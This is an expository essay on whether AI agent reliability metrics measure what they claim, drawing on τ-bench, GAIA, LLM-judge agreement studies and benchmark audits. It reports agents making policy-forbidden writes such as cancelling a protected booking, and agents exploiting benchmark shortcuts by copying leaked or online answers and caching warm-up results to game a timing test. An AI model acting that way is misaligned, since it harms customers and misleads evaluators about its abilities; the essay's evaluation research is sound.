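# Construct validity of reliability metrics for AI agents

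## What a reliability score claims, and what would make the claim valid

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running searches, writing to databases or executing code. Benchmarks for agents have mostly reported one figure, the share of tasks the agent completes. Researchers have since added metrics for how dependably an agent behaves, with names like "consistency", "fault robustness" and "safety". Anyone deploying an agent would want to know about those properties, so it matters whether the metrics measure them.

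Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the property it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing. Anxiety can't be observed directly, so a psychologist who calls a test a measure of anxiety has to justify the label. Agent reliability can't be observed directly either. Evaluators infer it by choosing tasks, running the agent, recording what happened and computing a score from the record, and factors other than reliability can affect the score at any of these steps.

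(Testing specialists also use the word "reliability" for how repeatable a measurement is. Agent reliability is a different thing, the dependability of the agent's behaviour. When two judges give the same verdict on the same behaviour, the term is rater agreement.)

### Agents and the two benchmarks

An episode is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. The trace is the record of everything the agent wrote during the episode, every tool call, and every result. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and passes on their results. The scaffold may also retry a failed call before any error reaches the model.

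A score may reflect the scaffold as well as the model. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tested models on the same questions in two scaffolds. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 58.2% correctly on its low setting in one scaffold and 55.8% on its high setting in the other. Because both the setting and the scaffold changed, these figures don't show which scaffold is better, but they suggest that a model's name alone doesn't adequately describe what was tested.

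Two benchmarks recur in work on agent reliability. One of them, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), simulates a customer-service desk. A second language model plays the customer, following a hidden instruction that specifies who the customer is and what they want. The agent talks to the customer, consults a policy document, and uses tools to look up and change records in a database. The benchmark has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline.

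When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the final database with a stored goal state. If the customer needed certain facts, such as a refund amount, the program also checks that the agent's replies contain them. The episode earns a reward of 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise. This is native scoring, meaning that the benchmark itself checks the result against a stored correct one. It needs no human marker, and it works because Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that the policy allows only one final database. They concede that a reward of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a good episode. For example, an agent can break the policy by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm, and the final database will still match the goal state.

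*GAIA* (Mialon et al., 2023) consists of 450 questions, at three levels of difficulty, that call for some mixture of reasoning, web browsing and tool use. They involve no customer and no policy. Each question has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list. A program standardizes the formatting of the agent's answer and marks it by near-exact match, so the mark doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at the answer. Kapoor and colleagues ran their agents on the 165 questions in the public validation set.

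### A cancellation that the policy forbids

In one of the airline episodes that Yao and colleagues print, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids the change, so the agent must reject the request. It can then propose cancelling and rebooking instead.

A simpler variant is more useful for analyzing metrics. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking that the airline's policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is identical to the initial one.

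The agent might look up the booking, check the policy and refuse. It might escalate (hand the customer over to a human), or give in to a persistent customer and cancel the booking. If the lookup tool times out, the agent might retry (call the same tool again), switch (find the booking by another route), or give up with an apology.

Of these, only the forbidden cancellation changes the booking. A scorer who checks only the bookings cannot tell an agent that applied the rule from one that stopped before reading it.

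### Construct validity

A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses attributes of people, but its reasoning also applies to AI agents. An operationalisation is the procedure and formula that turn the construct into a number. In the paper's example, an experimenter can operationalise an animal's hunger as the hours since its last meal, but a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the tissues will not accept this measure as equivalent, because it leaves out how much energy the animal has burned since then.

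The difference between a construct and the number used to measure it matters only when someone claims that the number measures the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. In their example, the test also correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of "tenseness", and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. Given these results, anxiety looks like a decent explanation of the scores and ambition looks like a poor one.

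The same step occurs when "got the same result on five runs out of five" turns into "reliable".

Four kinds of evidence bear on a step like that:

- Content evidence shows that the tasks are a fair sample of the situations the name covers. For an airline agent, some of the requests had better be forbidden ones.
- Criterion evidence is agreement between the score and an independent outcome that people want to predict, such as the number of wrongly cancelled bookings after launch.
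- Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones that work by a different method.
- Discriminant evidence is the absence of close agreement with measures of something else. If a robustness score rose and fell exactly with plain accuracy, it would be hard to argue that it measured robustness.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), treated all of these as parts of a single judgement about what a score means. On that view, no one kind of evidence is enough. A tester can also do without one kind, such as criterion evidence when no decent criterion exists, as long as the convergent and discriminant evidence supports the interpretation.

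Cronbach and Meehl also counted the algebra of the scoring rule as evidence about validity, which requires no new data. Many studies, for example, had measured empathy by how well a judge could predict the questionnaire answers of a person they had observed briefly. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on several attributes of the judge that affect how the judge sees anyone, so a high score was not evidence of skill at reading a particular person. Metrics for agents can be analysed in the same way because their formulas are short and public.

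They also warned that high stability can count for or against an interpretation, depending on the theory of the construct. An agent that cancels the forbidden booking in all five runs is perfectly stable, but whether it is reliable depends on what "reliable" means, and more data on the five runs can't settle that.

### Messick's two threats

Messick described two ways a score can fail to measure its construct properly, and held that both occur in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means the score leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means the score varies for reasons unrelated to the construct, which can lower or raise it. For example, heavy reading demands in a history test lower the marks of pupils who know their history but read poorly, while a comprehension passage that some pupils already know raises their marks.

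Each of these problems can occur in the cancellation case. If a benchmark contains no forbidden requests, its "safety" score doesn't measure whether the agent knows when to refuse, which is underrepresentation. Irrelevant easiness arises if the lookup tool breaks and the agent gives up, because the bookings stay unchanged and the episode can pass as a success. Irrelevant difficulty would arise if the stored goal state were wrong because the task writer believed the cancellation was allowed. An agent that correctly refused would then lose the point.

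People often disagree about what counts as irrelevant, an issue Messick called "tricky and contentious". Skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is a proper part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, an airline that buys a whole system can count the scaffold's automatic retries as part of what makes it dependable, while a researcher comparing models would consider them contamination because the scaffold, rather than the model, raises the score. Neither is mistaken, since they are using the same word for different constructs.

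### Validity belongs to an interpretation and a use

So "is this metric valid?" is an incomplete question. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Kane turned this idea into a procedure in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The tester writes out, as an argument, every inference that leads from the raw responses to the final claim or decision, and the assumptions each one needs. Validation then means checking whether the argument is complete and its assumptions are plausible.

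For the cancellation the argument might run as follows:

1. The bookings are unchanged, so the agent handled this request correctly.
2. It handled this request and others like it correctly, so it handles forbidden requests correctly in general.
3. It handles forbidden requests correctly in general, so the airline can let it work unsupervised.

A broken tool undermines step 1, and a benchmark with three forbidden requests, all worded alike, undermines step 2. Step 3 can fail even if steps 1 and 2 are sound, because the airline also has to know how serious a rare mistake would be.

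Cizek objects to this framing in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, arguing that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it, and that the confusion has held the field back. For agent metrics, the practical requirement seems to be much the same on either view. A score may be good enough for comparing this week's build with last week's and still be a bad basis for deciding to launch, so somebody has to make the case for the launch separately, whether or not they call it validity.

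### Reliability as engineers define it

In engineering, the classical definition of reliability is the probability that a system will do its job without failing, over a stated period and under stated conditions. If T is the time until the first failure, the reliability over a period t is R(t) = P(T > t). For example, if a type of pump has a reliability of 0.99 over 1,000 hours, about 99 in 100 such pumps would run that long at their rated pressure and temperature without failing.

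The definition takes three things for granted, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, spell out:

- a clear notion of failure;
- an operational profile, meaning a description of the demands the system will meet and how often it will meet each;
- a bounded set of operating conditions within which the promise holds.

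They argue that none of these is settled for agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or produce a result that looks acceptable but breaks an unstated rule, so it's unclear what counts as a failure. It may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, so there is no fixed mix of demands to average over. The conditions also change with the surrounding software, data and users.

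The forbidden cancellation illustrates each difficulty. The customer left without getting what they asked for, which may or may not count as a failure. The agent's handling of such requests greatly affects any overall probability if one caller in ten makes them, but hardly affects it if one in ten thousand does. And if the airline changes its policy, evidence collected under the old policy is about a different job.

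Rabanser and colleagues therefore offer what they call a "working operationalization": measures of behaviour that researchers can compute today, while the formal machinery is still missing. Their defence is historical. Software reliability engineering also began with people counting defects, and the formal models came later. (The acknowledgements record some pressure on this point. Comments from reviewers led the team to consider a title about measurement instead of definition, and they kept the old title because the preprint was already in circulation under it.)

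The reliability engineers Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) set a stricter standard in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They keep the classical definition of reliability and hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only when it comes with a failure definition, an operating envelope and documented evidence for the exact configuration in use. In their view, a system behaves reliably when it detects a gap in its own reasoning and abstains or escalates instead of inventing a conclusion. This implies that declining to finish a task can be a success, although the forbidden cancellation in the running example is similar but not identical, because there the agent has all the information it needs and the answer is simply no.

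Disagreement over what a term means can stop validation before it starts. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" for open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. The evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it doesn't. An airline's sales manager who counts every refusal as poor service and a compliance officer who wants to see refusals would likewise disagree about whether a given score measures an agent's reliability.

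Calling the metrics a "working operationalization", or a first step, does not exempt them from validation. They would need none if "reliability" were only shorthand for a formula's output, but Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that an organisation could require minimum consistency and safety scores before it moves an agent from a pilot into production. Such a requirement implies a claim about how the agent will behave in production, and that claim needs evidence. Rabanser and colleagues sensibly warn that optimising for the scores could create false security, and that evaluation should complement human oversight and monitoring, not replace them, but this leaves open how far an organisation can rely on a given threshold.

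### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues chose what to measure by surveying practice in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry, process control and other fields where failures can kill people. Four concerns recurred, and these became the four dimensions. The table follows their list of metrics and draws on the plain descriptions in *Methodology*, Princeton University's web page about the project's metrics.

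| Dimension | Metric | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome consistency | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Trajectory consistency (distribution) | Runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| Consistency | Trajectory consistency (sequence) | Runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resource consistency | Cost, time and number of calls stay steady across runs |
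| Robustness | Fault robustness | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment robustness | Accuracy holds up when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt robustness | Accuracy holds up when the instruction has new wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the actual rate of success |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on tasks that succeed than on tasks that fail |
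| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination in a single figure |
| Safety | Compliance | The agent breaks none of the stated rules |
| Safety | Harm severity | Violations, where they occur, are mild |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for better behaviour. The overall reliability score is the plain average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a high average.

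"Safety" here also means only that the damage stays bounded when an agent fails at legitimate work. It excludes deliberate attacks on the agent, though a reader who sees only the word on a chart may well assume it covers more. None of the twelve numbers in the table includes a period of time or a profile of demands, so none is a reliability in the engineer's sense. They indicate something that Rabanser and colleagues expect reliable systems to have, which makes them much like the psychologists' tests.

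The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The team ran each model on the 165 validation questions of GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them, such as wrong stored answers and ambiguous instructions. Each remaining airline task counts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy on that benchmark.

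Each model attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so the remaining variation comes mostly from hardware and server load. To test prompt robustness, they had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task. To test fault robustness, they made tools fail on purpose with a probability of 0.2, a technique called fault injection. Other runs changed the tools' naming conventions and data formats.

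After each task, a prompt told the agent to rate how sure it was that it had succeeded, and this rating was its confidence score. The safety scores came from an LLM judge, a language model that reads the trace and decides whether the agent broke a rule and how badly. Rabanser and colleagues list the judge as a limitation of the study because it may itself be unreliable. They also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and they say that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different reliability profiles.

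## How an episode is judged a success or a failure

Seven of the twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues compute are calculated from a pass-or-fail verdict on each episode: outcome consistency, the three robustness scores, calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. Errors in the verdicts therefore carry over into those metrics, and running the agent more times won't remove them.

An evaluator can judge an episode by comparing its result with an answer key, having a language model read the trace, or applying a simple rule to the trace. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) used all three methods on the same episodes from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Tasks in τ²-bench require the agent either to refuse or to make a correct change (*PolicyGuide*, 2026).

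### Three verdicts on one cancellation

One of Im's episodes is a real instance of the forbidden cancellation. The agent cancels the booking anyway, and the conversation ends politely.

Native scoring uses a stored list of the correct tool calls. For this task, the list contains no call that changes the database, so cancelling the booking makes the episode a failure.

The LLM judge doesn't have the stored answer. Im gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini the customer's scenario and the transcript, including the tool calls and up to 600 characters of each tool result, and asked for a pass or fail with a reason. Im did this twice per episode and counted a split vote as a pass. The judge passed the cancellation. Companies with a live agent usually rely on this kind of judge because nobody has written down the right outcome of each real conversation.

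The rule uses no model and compares two facts. The task expects a write if the stored list of correct calls contains at least one. A write occurred if the trace shows a write call followed by a result that isn't an error. Im calls this the "boundary evaluator", although "write rule" is a plainer name. It gives four labels:

| | A write occurred | No write occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **The task expects a write** | Correct action | Missed action |
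| **The task expects no write** | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

The forbidden cancellation counts as a premature commitment. When Im scores episodes as pass or fail, correct actions and correct refusals pass, and the other two outcomes fail.

Reducing the four labels to two loses information that an airline would want. A customer whose legitimate request isn't completed can phone the airline, but one whose booking is wrongly cancelled may lose the seat. Both episodes count as failures, so a robustness score based on passes falls by the same amount whether broken tools make the agent give up or make it cancel things it shouldn't.

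In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to find episodes where the agent gave in on 13 τ-bench airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal success rates on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

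The four labels are also crude. "Correct action" means only that an expected write occurred, so an agent that cancels the wrong reservation can receive this label. "Correct refusal" means only that nothing changed, which is also true if the lookup tool broke and the agent gave up. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the reference solution changes nothing on 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, so the check gives the same result for a correct run and for an agent that does nothing.

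Even telling whether a write occurred takes care. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes a program that labelled old τ-bench traces using identifiers to match each tool call to its result. Most of the traces reuse identifiers, so the program paired some completed writes with unrelated results. Pairing each call with the result directly after it fixed this.

### How often the evaluators agree

Im ran two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of four arrangements of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 episodes.

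The judge gave the same verdict on both readings of an episode 98.2% of the time but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes, so random variation in its verdicts can't explain that much disagreement.

In Im's counts, native scoring failed 1,007 episodes, and the judge passed 929 of them. Native scoring passed the other 1,153, and the judge failed 17 of those. The judge therefore passed about 96% of all episodes. A judge that passed every episode without reading it would agree with itself 100% of the time and with native scoring 53.4% of the time. The actual judge read the transcripts, and its agreement with native scoring was less than three percentage points higher.

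None of this shows which verdicts were right. To find out, two people labelled 120 of the episodes on three separate questions:

- Task correctness: did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly refuse an illegitimate one?
- Policy compliance: did the agent avoid violating the policy?
- Commitment correctness: did the agent write when it should have, and hold back when it shouldn't?

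The annotators had the policy, the transcript and the record of writes, but not the answer key or any evaluator's verdict. Im sampled some kinds of episode more heavily than others, and weighted the results to estimate agreement across all 2,160 episodes. The last row of the table shows the score an evaluator would get by passing every episode.

| Evaluator | Task correctness | Policy compliance | Commitment correctness |
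|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Write rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| LLM judge with policy document | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Passing every episode | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

In nearly all of its errors, the judge passes an episode that the humans failed. On task correctness, this happened in an estimated 39.9% of all cases, and the reverse happened in 1.8%. On policy compliance, no evaluator did better than passing every episode would. The two annotators also agreed least on policy compliance, so those labels are the least reliable.

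### Forbidden writes and stronger judges

The annotators confirmed 11 of the 120 episodes as premature commitments. The judge passed all 11, and did so again when Im added the full policy document to its prompt.

Missing evidence doesn't seem to explain these passes. Im had trimmed the 57 of 120 transcripts that were over the length limit, but with complete transcripts the judge still passed 10 of the 11 episodes without the policy and all 11 with it. Im then gave the complete transcripts to two stronger OpenAI models. The right-hand column counts mistakes on the 55 episodes that the annotators found correct on all three questions.

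| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Write rule | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, caught more forbidden writes than the other judges but still missed more than half. With the policy, it caught them all, largely because it failed nearly every episode. If an airline switched its judge from GPT-4.1 mini to Sol and gave it the policy, its agent's measured success rate would fall sharply even though the agent hadn't changed.

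With only eleven cases, the difference between passing 9 and passing 11 means very little. The write rule's perfect record on them means even less. Im counts an episode as a premature commitment when the annotators rejected the decision to write and the answer key expected no write. The rule flags every write the answer key didn't expect, so it was certain to catch all eleven.

A fairer test uses the 53 episodes in which the annotators found anything wrong with the decision about writing. Native scoring marked 40 of these as failures, Sol without the policy marked 34, the write rule 24, and GPT-4.1 mini between 6 and 9, depending on its prompt and input. In most of the episodes the write rule missed, a write was due and did occur, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

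Applying the rule also requires knowing whether the task calls for a write, which is part of the answer key. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. That seems optimistic for the running example, because whether a cancellation request should end in a cancellation depends on the fare and the customer's reason. The company would have to apply its policy to each booking, which is the job it gave the agent.

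The exact figures have other weaknesses. The annotators were Im and a colleague at the same company. All the judges came from one vendor, and the comparison over the full 2,160 episodes used only the weakest of them, a model version from April 2025. The general pattern is probably more reliable than the percentages, since a separate study of 9,876 τ²-bench traces, which Im cites, also found that judges were poor at identifying failed episodes.

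A bare fail also conceals whether the agent made a premature commitment. In Im's tests without safeguards, the agents did so in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail ones. Im added a second model that checked each write against the policy before it went through, then let the agent correct rejected writes, and then let the system block them. None of these safeguards significantly reduced premature commitments.

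In one retail episode, the checker rejected a legitimate order change five times because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The status was at character 950 of a tool result, but the software passed only the first 800 characters to the checker. The system blocked the change, and native scoring marked the episode as a failure. A leaderboard would count this failure against the agent, although the software around it was at fault.

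### Wrong answer keys

Native scoring came closest to the human labels, but it marked 9 of the 55 fully correct episodes as failures. τ-bench has many wrong answer keys, which produce this kind of error.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited the benchmark and concluded that its errors capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. It also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions too vague. An example of vagueness from the retail tasks would be a customer who asks to "pay with the credit card" but has several cards on file. The audit led Rabanser and colleagues to drop 24 airline tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26 lists the faults in the dropped tasks, including wrong passenger details, dates already in the past, and answer keys that contradict the policy.

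Kirgis and colleagues audited the same 50 tasks before they knew of that work, and found 25 flawed. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In five of the first nine, the key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids. Native scoring therefore fails an agent that correctly refuses, and the write rule labels the refusal a missed action, because both rely on the same key. Im used all 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, and Cuadron and colleagues reported in late 2025 that τ²-bench had inherited the errors. Unless someone has fixed them since, some of Im's missed actions were correct refusals.

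The two audits agree on 41 of the 50 tasks, including 20 that both list as flawed. Kirgis and colleagues count five of the 26 tasks in the "clean" set as flawed. Using a written rubric, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33.

Removing flawed tasks raises scores a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent solves on all five attempts. The average across 13 agents was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies about 1.6% on the flawed ones. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar rise for an agent built on the older GPT-4o, from 18.0% on all tasks to 26.5% after tasks with wrong answer keys were removed, and to 29.0% after tasks with bad instructions were removed too. Those percentages fit the same nine solved tasks out of 50, then 34, then 31, so the score rose only because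 there were fewer tasks to count.

Kirgis and colleagues started their audit from tasks that almost no agent passed, and their rubric considered only failed runs. This is a sensible way to find answer keys that mark correct behaviour as a failure, but it can't detect keys that accept incorrect behaviour, so any corrections it leads to can only raise scores.

The reliability metrics changed unevenly when Rabanser and colleagues compared the full and reduced task sets. Accuracy rose, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent. Calibration improved most. They expected this because an agent that is confident in a correct solution looks overconfident when an incorrect answer key marks it as a failure.

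Dropping miskeyed tasks didn't reliably improve consistency or robustness, probably because of how these metrics are calculated. An agent that fails a miskeyed task five times out of five counts as perfectly consistent, so dropping the task can lower the consistency score. Robustness is accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, so a task that the agent fails under both conditions doesn't change the ratio. A steady consistency score therefore isn't evidence that the answer keys are correct.

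### Violations behind a correct final state

Even with a correct key, native scoring almost never detects that an agent skipped a step the policy requires, such as asking the customer to confirm. Cuadron and colleagues compared failed and successful airline runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and found that each extra or missing database write cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. Much of that difference follows from scoring runs by comparing databases. Still, it means an agent loses little by guessing instead of checking if the guess is right.

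Estimates of how often successful episodes contain violations depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that on the τ²-bench airline tasks, 8 to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces with a perfect reward.

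The higher figure includes violations that have little practical importance. The most common violation in that study was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which accounted for 449 of the 723 violations across all the Claude traces. The benchmark's instructions forbid this, but no customer would care. Presumably, a much smaller share of episodes contain a violation that an airline would discipline an employee for.

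Im's policy labels can't establish whether a corrected mistake should count as a violation, because the annotators, who often disagreed in the first round, agreed to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation. Under that criterion, an agent that made a mistake and corrected it counts as compliant. A "policy compliance" metric could reasonably use this criterion or a stricter one that counts corrected mistakes as violations, but the two would give different numbers for the same agent, so anyone reporting the metric has to specify the criterion.

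### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent can also pass by finding the answer instead of working it out. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists three ways in which agents could reach the answers to GAIA questions in the team's own test software:

- Each task had an input file that held the correct answer. The scaffold passed on only one field of it, but the agent had access to the directory where the whole file lay.
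- Attachments came with file paths that included GAIA's name, so the agent could work out which benchmark it was taking.
- Many questions require web browsing, and the answers to the validation questions are online. The team found many cases of an agent going straight to a known copy.

For the final version of their study, the team removed the answers from the input files and the benchmark's name from the paths, and blocked common sites that host the benchmark. They also found faults that had made the tasks unfairly hard. For example, agents had failed every task involving an .xlsx spreadsheet because a software import was missing.

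Leaks like these can distort reliability metrics as well as accuracy. An agent that copies the answer will tend to be right on every run and under every rewording of the question, and it has good reason to report high confidence. Its consistency, prompt robustness and calibration should all look excellent.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for such shortcuts in 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. They hold that a score supports a claim about an ability only if success on the test requires that ability. They count a case only if the test *exposes* a shortcut, the agent *exploits* it, and the resulting score *misleads* by overstating the ability. A case counts if a grading program awards marks for an empty file, even though the agent did nothing clever, but not if an agent opens a hidden answer file and never uses it.

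An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, proposed the findings, and the team's software checked that each one pointed to real evidence in the trace, the submission and the grading record. On 53 traces that people had labelled, the judge detected 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest runs.

The share of traces with a misleading score varies widely across benchmarks. On Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark of scientific research tasks, 331 of 494 traces (67.0%) had a misleading score, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. On AutoLab, a set of research and engineering problems, 24 of 36 traces did. No other benchmark exceeded 21.7%, and five of the test sets had none.

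These rates need careful interpretation. The Frontier Science traces all come from passing runs, out of 960 runs in total, so the share among all runs may be much lower. For five other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, the team examined only traces that already looked suspicious. Frontier Science supplies about three quarters of all positive findings, so an overall rate would mostly reflect that benchmark.

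To measure the damage, Shao and colleagues subtract the score an agent gets without the shortcut from the score it gets with it. They could do this in five cases, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Case | Inflation |
|---|---|
| WildClawBench: full marks for an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench: a loophole in the evaluation software | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench: feedback that gave away hidden information | 0.835 |
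| A causal-discovery task that listed its variables in causal order | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science: copying from the source paper | 0.447 |

The team built the causal-discovery case as a probe, and the EdgeBench figures come from that benchmark's developers. All five show how bad a shortcut can be once an agent takes it, but they can't be averaged into an estimate for benchmarks in general.

Some shortcuts would be hard to spot without the trace. In one probe, a timing test used the same inputs for its warm-up and its measured run. The agent stored the results during the warm-up, so the test timed a lookup of about 0.009 milliseconds instead of the algorithm. Storing results for reuse is good programming practice, so nothing in the code looks like cheating. Other shortcuts may leave no evidence even in the trace. In three of the 53 hand-labelled runs, the agent answered from memory without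 using any tools, and the team treated those runs as outside the audit's scope.

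## Consistency over repeated runs

An agent that handles a request correctly once may mishandle the same request later. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and compute a score from the passes and failures.

### pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Evaluators average both over the tasks in a benchmark. Pass@k suits code generation, where a test suite can pick out an attempt that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench for work such as airline customer service, where the agent gets only one attempt at each customer's request.

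OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the average chance of solving a task on all of eight attempts, was about 25%. With a 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Some of the variation between runs came from the simulated customer, whose wording changes each time.

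Suppose two agents both have 60% accuracy. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others, so its pass^5 is 0.60. The other has a 60% chance of solving any task on each run, so its pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. To get these results, pass^5 has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. Raising the average accuracy to the fifth power would give 0.08 for both agents. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) warns against this mistake.

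They also compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning. Its single-attempt success rate rose in all five business scenarios; in banking support, for example, it rose from 48% to 62%. The two versions did not clearly differ on pass@5. The training seems mostly to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes solve.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so evaluators estimate them from n runs, of which c succeeded. The obvious estimate of pass^k, (c/n)^k, is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises it more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. Yao and colleagues instead take every possible group of k runs and calculate the share in which all k succeeded. That estimate is right on average, but it varies widely when n is small. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs, for which the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%,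 and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 17% of the time. With seven successes the estimate would have been 0, and with nine it would have been 20%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which used 20 runs per task, deliberately reports the biased estimate of pass^k because the unbiased one is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. Two published pass^k figures may therefore come from different formulas. The bias is in the opposite direction for pass@k, where *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that the obvious estimate is consistently too low.

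All these estimates assume the runs are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that shared conditions raise pass^k above its value under independence. Suppose a website is down on half of all days and an agent always succeeds when the site is up. If the evaluator runs all five attempts on one day, pass^5 is 0.50, whereas attempts on five unrelated days would give 0.03.

Extra runs don't make up for a shortage of tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found that the average success rate had a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which makes the result look nearly three times as precise as it is.

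### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half the runs succeed. With the true success probabilities in place of p̂, the steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0.04.

The preprint used a different formula, 1 − s²/(p̂(1 − p̂)), where s² is the sample variance over K runs, or the sum of squared deviations from the average divided by K − 1. For passes and fails, that sum is Kp̂(1 − p̂), so the fraction equals K/(K − 1) whenever the runs include both, regardless of the proportion. At five runs the fraction is 1.25, which gave a score of −0.25 that the software clipped to zero.

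| Successes in five runs | Preprint score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The preprint's figures measured the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed, but they gave an agent that succeeds four times in five the same score as one that succeeds half the time. Four readers independently reported the error, and the final paper corrects the formula.

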